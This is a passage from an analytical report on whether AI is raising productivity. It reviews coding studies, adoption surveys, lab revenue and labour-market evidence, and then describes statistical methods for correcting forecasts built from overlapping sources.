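This preference distorts the result. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take an hour by hand. AI would cut five to 15 minutes each and make no difference to the other five. If she keeps the first five out of the trial because she refuses to risk doing them by hand, METR will find no benefit, although AI would have saved her almost four hours out of ten. But her refusal doesn't prove that AI helps her. The developers in the first trial might have refused too, since they also believed that AI was making them faster.

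### The same tools at another software company

Programmers outside the labs can see similar gains if they work under similar conditions. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a mid-sized company that sells customer-support software and doesn't limit its engineers' use of AI. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a set of code changes that others check before it is merged into the main program.

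The company more or less reached its goal in April 2026. Pull requests per active developer had risen from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3, or 2.09 times as many, and the company labelled about 90 per cent of its pull requests as AI-authored. Companies that don't train their own models can therefore also have high shares of AI-written code.

Not all of the increase was due to AI. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, and subtracted the change among colleagues whose AI use had stayed the same. That reduced the gain to 1.46 times, their main estimate. Two other methods put the average gain after adoption at only 14 and 18 per cent, and neither was statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. The researchers think these methods understate an effect that grows with practice. Output rose by only about 12 per cent when a developer first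 used AI and roughly doubled after nine months, so a short experiment would have missed most of the gain.

The programmers don't seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, because the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. They also worked only about one extra day a month. Spending on Claude Code rose twentyfold in nine months to $856 per developer per month, but that is still small compared with an engineer's salary.

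Adopting AI raised output by 44 per cent in projects that the company had started since 2022, but by only 12 per cent in older ones, a gain that could have been chance. The newer projects also used more modern technology, so the age of the code may not be the cause of the difference. Either way, a bank whose systems date from the 1990s should expect a smaller gain than a start-up or an AI lab whose oldest code is a few years old.

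The company also had trouble checking so much code. The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of people reviewing them rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share that received a written comment from a person fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. AI reviewers took over much of the checking. Programmers did not have to reverse a larger share of changes afterwards, but a subtle security flaw might go unnoticed for years.

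He and his colleagues regard their result as an upper bound for the industry, because few companies offer unlimited tools, many new projects and such a strong push from leadership.

### From code to software that people use

Companies and customers care more about working software than about pull requests. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tracked the work of more than 100,000 GitHub developers from the first line of code to the finished release. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier. Comparing adopters with developers who seemed not to be using AI at the time would have been less reliable, because some of those developers were probably using it privately.

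The table shows developers' output after they adopted all three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a programmer, and agents that work alone.

| Measure of output | Compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

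AI seems to have transformed the work if you count only lines of code, but it looks more like a useful tool if you count only releases. Insiders are usually closer than their customers to the measures at the top of the table, such as lines of code.

Demirer and colleagues also looked at four places where people download software, including Apple's and Google's app stores. The number of new apps had grown since mid-2025, sharply at Apple and hardly at all on SourceForge, an older site. But total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen on any of the four, and a larger share of new apps had almost no users. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need more time to discover them. The data also leave out software that companies build for their own use, which could account for much of the benefit. And because agents that work alone became widely available only in mid-2025, some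 of the code they wrote may not have reached users yet.

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains by a bottleneck: people still have to review, test and launch what AI writes. A simplified version of their model has only two inputs, code (c) and human work (h). Both start at 1 and count equally, and output is

(½c^ρ + ½h^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The number σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily more of one input makes up for a lack of the other. They estimate it at 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3. If code rises to 2.8 and human work stays the same, output rises to

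(½ × 2.8^(−3) + ½)^(−1/3) = 1.24

Past a certain point, speeding up review and testing would raise output far more than speeding up coding. Even with unlimited code, output would reach only 1.26, but if people also got through 20 per cent more review and testing, it would rise from 1.24 to 1.47.

Kwa thinks the bottleneck at Anthropic can't be that severe. His model also lets researchers shift time between tasks. In it, an elasticity of 0.3 would fit an eightfold increase in code only if AI had made coding about 114 times as fast and researchers now spent just 3.5 per cent of their time on it, which he finds implausible. So either the labs have worked around the bottleneck better than most GitHub developers, in which case other companies might learn to do the same, or much of their extra code is worth little, in which case insiders are overrating the gains even in their own workplace. Anthropic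 says that human code review has become a bottleneck.

### First in line or a special case

An insider could accept all of this and still believe that other work will follow the same path as software. Most studies of AI in law, consulting and customer support have found productivity gains of roughly 15 to 50 per cent, according to the literature review by Demirer and colleagues, but they mostly tested early chatbots. Programmers gained about as much from the first generation of tools, when autocomplete raised their commits by 40 per cent. Agents later brought the total gain to 180 per cent. The gap between programmers using agents and lawyers using an early chatbot therefore partly reflects improvements in AI tools between 2023 and 2026.

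Bottlenecks can also move. The customer-support software company automated much of its review within months of setting its target. Anthropic estimates that an AI reviewer checking every past change to its code would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on its website. Nobody was using AI reviewers on this scale two years ago. If AI learns to do the work at each new bottleneck, the gains at the bottom of the table could catch up with those at the top.

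Gains in coding may not carry over to other work, because AI got good at coding partly because code is easy to check. Developers could train models on millions of problems that a computer marks automatically. There is no equivalent test for a merger agreement, and a doctor may not know for months whether a treatment worked. Progress in law and medicine could therefore be slower. Demirer and colleagues warn that their numbers may not apply outside software, because it is by far the most advanced use of generative AI.

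Customer support should be the first occupation to show whether the gains carry over. Like coding, it consists mostly of short tasks on a computer, and a company learns within days whether a customer has come back with the same problem. A good trial would let AI agents issue refunds and change accounts in randomly chosen teams, and count how many problems each team solved for good per dollar. Because the company would assign whole teams, workers couldn't keep their favourite tasks out of the trial, as developers in METR's study did. If the number of problems solved per dollar rose with each generation of tools, software would look like the first of several occupations to change. If agents answered three times as many messages but customers kept calling back, the gain would not have reached customers, much as happened with the new apps.

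In law, a good study would measure how many contracts a firm completes per lawyer, what its clients pay, and how often someone later finds a costly mistake, rather than how many documents it drafts. Contracts are a fairer test than lawsuits because both sides usually want to finish. If a firm completed twice as many contracts per lawyer at half the price, with no increase in mistakes, that would be strong evidence that lab staff had not generalised too far from their own work. The evidence would be even stronger if the firm's partners had no special interest in AI.

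Medicine is the hardest case to interpret. A hospital could measure how many patients each doctor treats and how healthy those patients are six months later, instead of how many minutes AI saves on writing notes. But if these measures barely improved, the cause might be a law that requires a doctor to approve every prescription, even when the AI's choice is correct. Slow progress in medicine would therefore be weak evidence about whether software is a special case. Rapid progress would be much stronger evidence, because medicine lacks nearly every advantage that the labs have.

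## What adoption, productivity and employment data show

Until researchers run such trials, most evidence about work outside software comes from surveys, company accounts and official statistics. These cover far more people than a trial does, but they make it much harder to isolate AI's effect.

### Firms, workers and users

The US Census Bureau surveys a rotating panel of 1.2 million businesses, a sixth of them every two weeks. It used to ask whether a firm used AI in "producing goods or services". In November 2025 it began asking about AI use in "any of its business functions", according to the Federal Reserve (2026). A bakery that used a chatbot only to write job adverts would probably have answered no to the old question and yes to the new one.

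By September 2025, 7 to 13 per cent of firms, depending on their size, answered yes to the Census Bureau's old question about AI use, as Willison (2026) shows in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*. Two months later, 17.3 per cent of all firms answered yes to the new question, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Most of that jump probably came from the change in wording. The rise since then, to 24.6 per cent by early October 2026, is better evidence of growth.

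Figures from other surveys range from 16 to 86 per cent. The table combines these Census figures with results from three other surveys. Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* surveyed American employees. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. The third survey, described in The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026), covered business leaders who had been through a Goldman Sachs training programme.

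| Who counts as a user | Share | Date |
|---|---|---|
| US firms that used AI in the past two weeks | 24.6% | Early October 2026 |
| The same, firms with at least 250 employees | 40.7% | October 2026 |
| US employees who use AI at work daily | 16% | August 2026 |
| US employees who use it a few times a week or more | 32% | August 2026 |
| US employees who use it a few times a year or more | 53% | August 2026 |
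| Firms in four countries that "actively use" AI | 69% | Published March 2026 |
| Small businesses in the Goldman Sachs programme | 86% | August 2026 |

Much of the difference between AI adoption rates for firms and for workers arises because the rate for firms counts every firm equally, whatever its size. Suppose a town has one firm with 91 employees and nine one-person firms. If only the large firm uses AI, then 10 per cent of firms use it, but 91 per cent of workers are at a firm that does. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that 18 per cent of American firms used AI around the end of 2025, but 32 per cent when it weighted each firm by its number of employees.

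Workers also use AI without their employers' involvement. In November 2025, about 41 per cent of individuals reported using generative AI for work, according to *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026). An accountant who pastes a letter into a free chatbot counts in that survey, even if her manager truthfully tells the Census Bureau that the firm doesn't use AI.

Counts of ChatGPT users are an even poorer measure of economic change. OpenAI claimed 800 million weekly users in October 2025, but that count is worldwide and includes people who ask for recipes or help with homework, so it could double without any company changing how it works.

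Surveys of how deeply firms use AI show more modest adoption. Executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. Even if AI doubled what they got done in that time, a 40-hour week would produce less than 4 per cent more. Just 15 per cent of respondents in the Goldman Sachs survey had fully integrated AI into their core operations. In a PYMNTS survey reported in *Apollo Says AI Has Shown 'Zero' Payoff Outside Tech* (2026), 89 per cent of executives used agents somewhere in the business, but 78 per cent would let them read company systems and not act on them. Only 2 per cent would let agents run routine work on their own.

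Large companies are scaling up AI agents faster than smaller ones. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a McKinsey survey in which 40 per cent of respondents from organisations with revenue above $1 billion said they were scaling up agents, compared with 27 per cent a year earlier. At smaller organisations the share stayed at 22 per cent. A company can count as scaling agents if it does so in a single department, and the 1,719 respondents did not come from a random sample of the world's companies.

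A person who judges AI adoption by their colleagues could easily misjudge it, because use varies widely by industry. Gallup found that 44 per cent of employees in the technology industry used AI daily, nearly three times the share among all employees. In seven of the ten industries it tracks, the share was between 8 and 17 per cent.

Ordinary firms have recently predicted their own adoption of AI quite well. TechInformed describes a paper from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis that compares firms' plans with what they were doing six months later. In 2023 firms expected the share using AI to grow by more than a quarter in six months, but it grew by 14 per cent. At the end of 2025 just over 20 per cent expected to be using AI within six months, and in the second quarter of 2026 just over 21 per cent were. It therefore makes sense to consult firms' plans before the labs' expectations when forecasting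 adoption over the next six months.

### What customers pay the labs

Insiders have much stronger economic evidence in the labs' sales. Survey respondents lose nothing by exaggerating, but customers who pay for AI every month presumably think it is worth the money.

A run rate is a company's recent revenue scaled up to a full year, usually the latest month multiplied by twelve. Reuters, citing one source, put Anthropic's run rate at more than $65 billion at the end of July 2026. Axios, citing unnamed sources, put OpenAI's near $70 billion in late September. Neither figure is audited. A report in August had put OpenAI's run rate at a little over $40 billion, so the later figure may be too high, or the two figures may use different definitions.

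At face value, the two companies together were taking in $135 billion a year. American GDP is roughly $32 trillion, so

135 / 32,000 = 0.0042

or 0.42 per cent. The two companies and xAI had a combined run rate of only $30.4 billion at the end of 2025, so sales more than quadrupled within about nine months. Hardly any company has grown that fast from so large a base, and a sceptic who thinks AI is mostly hype has to explain why so many customers keep buying more.

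The 0.42 per cent is a comparison of sizes, not a share of GDP, because much of the revenue comes from abroad. GDP also leaves out what one business buys from another to make its products, because the price of those products already includes it. When a bank pays Anthropic for help processing loans, the payment is a cost of making loans, like its electricity bill.

The benefit to customers matters more for productivity, and revenue alone says little about its size. Suppose Americans account for half of the increase of about $105 billion since the end of 2025, and each dollar they spend saves three dollars' worth of work. Their net gain is then two dollars for every dollar spent:

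52.5 × 2 = $105 billion

which is about a third of one per cent of GDP. If each dollar saves only $1.20, the gain is $10.5 billion, or 0.03 per cent. The same sales figures fit a noticeable boost to American productivity and a negligible one.

The sales could also come from a narrow part of the economy. The customer-support software company described in the previous section spent $856 per developer per month on Claude Code, or about $10,300 a year. At that rate, 13 million programmers would account for the whole $135 billion. Many buyers are actually consumers and other office workers, but revenue could reach this level without AI spreading far beyond software.

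Some customers are also start-ups spending their investors' money. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, thinks start-ups with venture capital are increasing their spending on AI while mainstream companies are unwilling to pay for the newest models, according to TechRadar's *Top economist warns AI is giving 'zero financial payoff' to many firms*. If a start-up pays a lab a dollar for the AI behind a service it sells for 50 cents, the lab's revenue overstates what the final customer thinks AI is worth, and the start-up can continue only while investors are willing to cover the loss.

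### Productivity in firms and in national statistics

In McKinsey's survey, 80 per cent of respondents said AI had improved their own productivity, but 37 per cent attributed any of their organisation's operating profit to it, the same share as a year earlier. Only 6 per cent attributed at least 5 per cent of operating profit to AI and called its impact significant.

Yotzov and colleagues found even less effect. In the March 2026 revision of their paper, nine in ten executives reported that AI had made no difference to employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years. The February version put the share at over 80 per cent, a figure that still circulates. The revised share for productivity alone is 89 per cent, according to People Matters.

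Both employees and executives could be telling the truth. If a third of a firm's staff save 4 per cent of their working week, the firm saves 1.3 per cent of its labour, and an executive could easily miss that or reasonably consider it negligible. Some workers also overestimate the time they save, as programmers did in METR's trial, and others may spend it writing unnecessarily long reports. Most of the three years in question also came before AI agents were very useful.

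The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent and output by 0.8 per cent over the next three years. These forecasts may be optimistic, but they are far smaller than many insiders expect. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed 734 executives and concluded that revenue probably rises some time after productivity does. They also found that the typical firm buys subscriptions and invests little in new equipment, unlike firms in earlier waves of technology. Firms that also reorganise may gain more. In McKinsey's survey, nearly three-quarters of the 6 per cent of respondents with large gains said their organisation had fundamentally redesigned some of its work, compared with a quarter of the others. However, only 92 respondents reported large gains, and well-run companies may be better at both redesigning work and benefiting from AI.

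In a note of 24 October quoted by PYMNTS, Slok made the harsher claim that AI had produced "zero financial payoff to corporate America outside of tech". He cites revenue per worker, which is rising at the seven largest technology companies but flat at the other 493 companies in the S&P 500, a list of large American firms. In an earlier note, *The Buyers of AI Are Still Waiting for the Payoff*, Slok (2026) reported that AI spending was not showing up in those 493 companies' profit margins either.

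"Zero" is too strong, because AI can bring real gains without changing either of Slok's measures, revenue per worker and profit margins. Suppose AI lets every insurer handle the same number of policies with 10 per cent fewer staff, their other costs fall in proportion, and competition forces them to cut premiums by 10 per cent. Both measures stay the same, although each worker handles 11 per cent more policies and customers pay less. Margins also change for many reasons unrelated to AI. Slok notes that health care margins have halved since 2015, and a modest saving from AI would be hard to see against such a large fall. His data are good evidence against a large gain for companies that use AI, but they can't rule out a small one, or a larger gain that went to the public.

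Official productivity statistics look more favourable to AI. American output per hour rose at an annual rate of 3.6 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). It was 2.1 per cent higher than a year earlier, and the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics used that figure in the title of its summary. Productivity has grown by 2.2 per cent a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5 per cent between 2007 and 2019.

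That acceleration is weak evidence of an AI effect, though an insider might see one in it, because the faster period began three years before ChatGPT was released. It includes the pandemic, when many low-paid workers lost their jobs, which by itself raised average output per hour. Growth over the latest year was slightly below the average since 2019, so there is no sign yet that better models have pushed it higher. Weak figures wouldn't prove that AI is useless, because they could be the dip of the J-curve described earlier.

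### Young workers and everyone else

Total employment shows no sign of a crisis. American unemployment was 4.0 per cent in November 2026, half a percentage point lower than a year earlier, according to IndustryWeek's *November Jobs Report* (2026), although employers cut 6,000 jobs that month. Workers' share of economic output has fallen to 53 per cent, its lowest since records began in 1947. Either automation or rising profits in a few dominant companies could cause this.

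Managers outside the labs have overestimated job losses too. In 2025, 32 per cent of respondents to McKinsey's survey expected AI to shrink their workforce within a year. In 2026, only 14 per cent said it had, but 39 per cent expected it to in the next year. McKinsey found the same pattern among the 552 people who answered in both years, so a change in the sample doesn't explain it. The managers may have absorbed the labs' expectations through the press and their consultants, or they may underestimate how hard it is to run a department with fewer people.

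Young workers are the main exception to otherwise stable employment. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), the Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used records from ADP, which runs payrolls for many American employers, to study workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as programming and customer service. After generative AI spread, employment in this group fell by 13 per cent relative to less exposed occupations, even when the economists compared workers within the same firm. Employment of older workers in the exposed occupations held up. Although the title of an August 2026 update begins "No Widespread Displacement", the gap for young workers had widened to 19 per cent.

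Two other well-known studies found almost no effect on the labour market. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records of their pay and hours. Workers who used chatbots saved about 3 per cent of their time on average, but their earnings and hours barely changed, and the first version of the paper ruled out average effects larger than 1 per cent. In October 2025, the Budget Lab at Yale reported no discernible disruption in the United States after comparing how fast the mix of occupations had changed since ChatGPT's release with how fast it changed when computers and the internet spread.

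These results conflict less than they seem, because each study design can miss effects that another detects. The Yale measure covers the whole labour force. Suppose 2 million of 160 million American workers are young people in highly exposed occupations. If 19 per cent of them moved to other occupations, that would be 380,000 people, or 0.24 per cent of the workforce. A change that small would be indistinguishable from ordinary shifts between occupations. If employers gave the same jobs to older workers instead, the mix of occupations wouldn't change at all.

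The Danish study mainly follows people who already have jobs, so it provides little evidence about graduates who were not hired. Its comparison of users with non-users would not detect an effect that was the same for both groups, such as falling pay for all translators because clients now expect lower prices. Its surveys date from 2023 and 2024, and Danish employers may respond differently from American ones.

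The Stanford design has the opposite weakness. Comparing workers within a firm removes the effect of anything that affects the whole firm, such as a lost contract, but not the effect of a shock to junior programmers everywhere. Such a shock occurred when interest rates rose and technology companies stopped hiring after their pandemic expansion. The 19 per cent is also a relative figure. Even if nobody had been dismissed, the gap would be 19 per cent if young people's employment stayed the same in exposed jobs and grew by 23 per cent in other jobs.

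A more convincing study would compare similar firms in the same industry that adopted AI at different times, and check whether each stopped hiring juniors soon after adopting it. Executives' accounts suggest that any effect is still small and uneven. Baslandze and colleagues found that larger companies expected to cut routine clerical jobs, while smaller companies expected to add technical jobs. In Yotzov and colleagues' survey, executives expected AI to reduce employment at their firms by 0.7 per cent over three years, while employees expected it to increase employment by 0.5 per cent.

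### How long a real gain could stay hidden

The executives forecast a 1.4 per cent productivity gain over three years, or just under half a percentage point a year. Sustained for a decade, that rate would produce several times the gain Acemoglu predicted. If AI were already adding that much, how soon would anyone know?

Suppose that productivity growth in a typical year strays from its long-run average by s percentage points for reasons unrelated to AI, and that each year's deviation is independent of the others. The average over T years is then uncertain by about s/√T. Statisticians usually want an effect to be at least twice its uncertainty before they take it seriously. For a boost of d points a year, this requires

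T = (2s/d)²

| True boost to yearly growth | Years needed if s = 1 | Years needed if s = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 16 | 36 |
| 1 point | 4 | 9 |
| 3 points | less than 1 | 1 |

The first row shows why economists can study the same statistics for years and still disagree about whether AI matters. A boost of three points, as in the last row, would be visible almost at once, which makes it hard to claim that AI has already transformed the economy.

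After 16 years, chance would still hide the boost about half of the time. An 80 per cent chance of detecting it would take about 32 years. The formula also assumes that economists know exactly how fast productivity would have grown without AI. If they estimate this from the 12 years between 2007 and 2019, with s equal to 1, the estimate is uncertain by 0.29 points. That is more than half of the boost they are looking for, so no amount of waiting would be enough. The acceleration of 0.7 points since 2019 is likewise only about one and a half times its uncertainty and could be due to chance.

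The calculation is too pessimistic if productivity tends to return to its trend after bad years. Suppose productivity follows a steady, known trend and strays from it only temporarily, typically by 1 per cent. After four years, a boost of half a percentage point a year would raise productivity 2 per cent above that trend, twice the usual deviation, and economists could detect it. Actual productivity has both temporary and lasting shocks, so detecting such a boost would probably take between four years and several decades.

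Revisions to the data make the effect harder to measure. Haver Analytics reported that American productivity grew 4.9 per cent in the third quarter of 2025 and warned readers to treat quarterly figures cautiously. The Bureau of Labor Statistics later raised that figure to 5.2 per cent. It also raised average growth since 2019 from 2.0 to 2.2 per cent, largely because of revisions to hours worked, and this change is nearly half the size of the effect. In November 2026 the Commerce Department raised its estimate of third-quarter GDP growth from 3.4 to 4.3 per cent, according to RTTNews' *U.S. GDP Surges Much More Than Previously Estimated In Q3* (2026), so the productivity figure published earlier that month may rise as well. Britain's statisticians recently changed how they measure labour, which raised their estimate of average annual productivity growth between 1997 and 2024 from 1.1 to 1.3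 per cent, according to News Anyway's *UK output per hour rises 2.5 per cent year on year* (2026).

Comparing industries should show whether AI is raising productivity sooner than the national average will. If it is, productivity should grow faster in technology, finance and professional services, where employees use AI most, than in industries that use it little. A recession or a change in statistical method that affected every industry equally would not distort the comparison. But the industries that use AI most are also among those whose output is hardest to measure. If a law firm answers a client's question in an hour instead of a day and charges less for it, statisticians must decide whether the firm produced the same service more cheaply or produced less.

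## How a forecaster can correct for echo effects

Economic statistics may take years to show how much AI matters. Until then, forecasters have to rely partly on other people's opinions, many of which come from the same few sources. A forecaster can't eliminate this problem, but she can avoid most of the double counting if she starts correcting for it before she talks to anyone.

### Write down a view first

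An independent impression is the view a person would hold without counting other people's opinions as evidence. A forecaster should write hers down before she asks her colleagues, or she won't be able to tell later how much of her estimate came from them. She should include a milestone, a date, a probability and her main reasons. For example, she might give AI a 10 per cent chance of matching people at most office work by the end of 2030, because the models she uses still lose track of long projects.

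Independent forecasting also benefits the group. *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds* (Da and Huang, 2019) describes experiments on Estimize, a website where people forecast company earnings. The experiments restricted the information available to randomly selected users, and the consensus was more accurate when people forecast independently. Estimize switched to a "blind" platform in November 2015. As in the cascade model described earlier, people who copy others' answers leave their own evidence out of the average.

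A drawback of writing down a view is that people tend to cling to it. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2012), in *Exploiting the Wisdom of Others to Make Better Decisions*, had people estimate the calories in various foods using other people's estimates. Participants who could not first form their own estimate made better use of the advice than those who could. So when the forecaster later combines opinions, she should treat her own as one among several, unless she has a specific reason to think she knows more.

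### Count sources as well as people

Next, the forecaster needs to find out where each opinion came from. She can ask each person which forecaster's prediction they started from, and what they would think if that forecaster had said the opposite.

Some forecasters say whose work they rely on. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* (June 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander gave a 50 per cent chance that by 2034 AI would be able to do 90 per cent of knowledge-work jobs. He cited METR's time-horizon chart among his reasons and said that he mostly deferred to the AI Futures Project, preferring Eli Lifland's later dates to Daniel Kokotajlo's earlier ones. Anyone who has already counted Lifland's forecast and METR's chart should therefore give Alexander's estimate very little additional weight.

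Numbers can also lose their context as people pass them on. *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) surveyed 67 experts about "digital minds", meaning computer systems capable of subjective experience. To estimate the chance of digital minds by 2030, one respondent started from a lower bound of 0.1 per cent, taken from a philosophy paper. Someone who saw only that number would not know that it was deliberately generous to sceptics and that the paper treated the true chance as much higher.

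Different forecasting methods can share sources too. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) found that expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power had all moved towards earlier dates. They considered this agreement stronger evidence because the methods were independent. But people who trade on prediction markets read the surveys, and both groups may have seen the same charts. The review may also share sources with the forecasts, because language models wrote most of its first draft, under human direction, and had presumably learned from much of the same writing about AI.

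Once the forecaster knows roughly how much her sources overlap, a standard formula from statistics can tell her how many independent opinions she really has. Suppose n people make estimates whose errors have the same variance, σ², and every pair of errors has the same correlation, ρ. The variance of their average is

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

The average of m independent estimates has a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent people who would be as informative as the n correlated ones:

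m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

For ten people with a correlation of 0.45, this is 10 / 5.05, or about two. Suppose the forecaster starts with a 10 per cent probability that AGI is coming by 2030, or odds of one to nine, and doubles her odds for each independent report that it is. If she counts all ten people, she doubles the odds ten times and reaches 99 per cent, but if she counts them as two, she reaches about 31 per cent.

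| Correlation between errors | Ten people count as | Resulting probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 99% |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 81% |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 57% |
| 0.45 | 2.0 | 31% |
| 0.75 | 1.3 | 21% |
| 1 | 1 | 18% |

Even a small correlation matters, and adding more people doesn't help much. As the number of people n grows, the equivalent number of independent people m approaches 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation. With a correlation of 0.45, a thousand people count as only 2.2 independent people.

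The doubling assumes that a colleague is twice as likely to expect AGI by 2030 if it is coming by then as if it isn't. The formula was designed for averages. It is exact for counting doublings if everyone's errors follow bell curves of the same width and everyone's report is equally strong. Otherwise, it is an approximation.

The value of 0.45 is an illustration. A forecaster can't estimate the true value of ρ from how much people agree, because ρ is the correlation between their *errors*. People who agree because they all know the right answer make hardly any errors. The best evidence about ρ would come from checking whether, in old forecasts, the same people were wrong about the same questions in the same direction.

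The calculation should also account for where the forecaster got her own view. If her 10 per cent came from METR's chart, her errors are correlated with those of everyone else who relied on it, and even two doublings are too many.

The formula also assumes that everyone's errors are equally correlated, which is rarely true of real groups. Suppose six of the ten people rely on METR's chart, so that their errors have a correlation of 0.8, while the other four have unrelated sources. The six count as 6 / (1 + 5 × 0.8) = 1.2 independent opinions, and the whole group as 5.2 if the forecaster weights the opinions properly. Adding another person who relies on the chart would raise that total by less than 0.01, while adding someone with a separate source would raise it by 1. After talking to a few engineers at one lab, the forecaster would therefore learn more from a hospital manager than from another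 engineer, even if the manager knows far less about AI.

### Ask people what others will say

Two other methods need no estimate of ρ but require an extra survey question. In *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information Is Shared*, Palley and Soll (2019) asked people for their own best judgement and their estimate of everyone else's average judgement. They called this way of combining the answers pivoting.

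To see how pivoting works, suppose a large group has seen a chart that points to AGI in 2030. Everyone also has private experience, perhaps from trying AI in their own industry. These experiences vary, but on average they point to 2040, which is the right answer. People give the chart and their experience equal weight, so their average forecast is 2035. That is too early because the average counts the chart once for every person who saw it.

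When they predict one another's forecasts, they know that the others have seen the chart, but they can only guess at the others' experience. Their best guess is that it points to the date they themselves expect, which is 2035 on average. They therefore predict an average forecast halfway between 2030 and 2035, or 2032.5. This is closer to the chart than their own forecasts are, so the difference shows which way the private evidence points. The simplest version of the method, the minimal pivot, moves the average by that difference:

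2035 + (2035 − 2032.5) = 2037.5

In *Neutral Pivoting*, Rilling (2024) proposed moving the forecast twice as far, which gives exactly 2040 here. If only half the group had private experience, this would give about 2036, which is still too early but better than the plain average of 2032.5. He proved that, under the model's assumptions, doubling is the largest correction that is never worse on average than leaving a large crowd's forecast unchanged.

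In tests on data from 12 experiments, Rilling's method always beat the plain average. In one set of experiments, people estimated how often a biased coin would land heads. The method reduced the typical error by about 30 per cent when each person had seen different extra flips, but by only 8 per cent when everyone with extra information had seen the same ones. Lab employees are often in the second situation, because they have all used the same unreleased model.

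Caviola and Saad's survey contains nearly the right data for pivoting. Experts estimated how likely digital minds were by 2040 and predicted the median answer in their own group. Pivoting is meant for averages rather than medians, so the last column of the table is only an illustration.

| Group | Respondents | Median forecast | Average prediction of that median | Minimal pivot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
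| AI research and policy experts | 18 | 50% | 32% | 68% |
| Digital-minds researchers | 18 | 50.5% | 42% | 59% |
| Philosophers and other academics | 20 | 35% | 33.2% | 37% |
| Professional forecasters | 7 | 15% | 30.4% | below 0% |

Pivoting would move the AI experts and the professional forecasters further apart, and would give the forecasters an impossible probability. The method treats any difference between a group's forecast and its prediction as a sign of good private evidence, but these two groups differ in opposite directions, so they can't both be right. Palley and Soll also found the minimal pivot less effective when the true probability is close to 0 or 1, which is a serious limitation for questions such as whether AGI will arrive next year.

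Caviola and Saad suggest several reasons why the AI experts underestimated their peers. The experts may have thought that they had special insight or that other people were too cautious. Their colleagues may avoid admitting to short timelines. Or the experts may have judged their field's opinion correctly, and the survey reached a disproportionate number of believers. In that case, 32 per cent would be closer to the field's real view, and adjusting to 68 would move the estimate in the wrong direction.

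The second method is for questions with a few fixed answers. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, propose choosing the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that more people give than the group predicted. They asked people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most said yes, because it is a large and famous city, and expected nearly everyone to agree. The minority who knew that the capital is Harrisburg expected to be outnumbered. More people therefore answered "no" than the group had predicted, so the method correctly selects "no".

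Across 490 questions the method made 21.3 per cent fewer errors than a majority vote, with a reduction of 48 per cent on state capitals but only 14 per cent on general knowledge. To use it for AI, a survey could ask "Given current evidence, is AGI by 2035 more likely than not?" and then "What percentage of respondents will say yes?" The words "given current evidence" follow a recommendation by Prelec and colleagues, who point out that the method can find only the answer that best fits what people know. This limit matters more for AI than for state capitals, because some people knew that Harrisburg is the capital of Pennsylvania but nobody can yet know whether AGI will arrive by 2035.

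An experiment with art prices suggests that correcting for shared information could favour insiders as well as sceptics. An art professional looking at a $100,000 work had about a 30 per cent chance of saying that it was worth more than $30,000, but a majority of the panel said so only 10 per cent of the time. Each professional knew that expensive works are rare, and the vote counted this shared knowledge once per person. A poll of economists may likewise count each economist's knowledge that no advanced economy has sustained double-digit growth as separate evidence.

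### Ask the people who are missing

A forecaster can't calculate the opinions of people a survey never reached, but can compare its results with those of a more representative survey. Caviola and Saad recruited through digital-minds research groups, AI organisations and professional contacts, and they warn that they probably had too many respondents who found digital minds plausible or important. They recommend also consulting a larger and more representative survey of AI researchers that Caviola and other colleagues published the same year. In that survey, the median researcher gave a 50 per cent chance of AI with subjective experience by 2050. Caviola and Saad's median was also 50 per cent by 2050, but they had asked about a harder milestone, systems that could be benefited or harmed at least about as much as a typical person. A representative sample should have given a lower figure for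 that milestone, so the matching medians don't show that selection had little effect.

The best protection is to define the population before knowing anyone's views. A researcher could list everyone who published at certain conferences, or everyone to whom a lab offered a research job in a given year, and survey a random sample. She should also offer a five-minute version of the survey to people who ignore the long one. If the answers to the short version differ from those of people who replied at once, the original result probably needs correcting.

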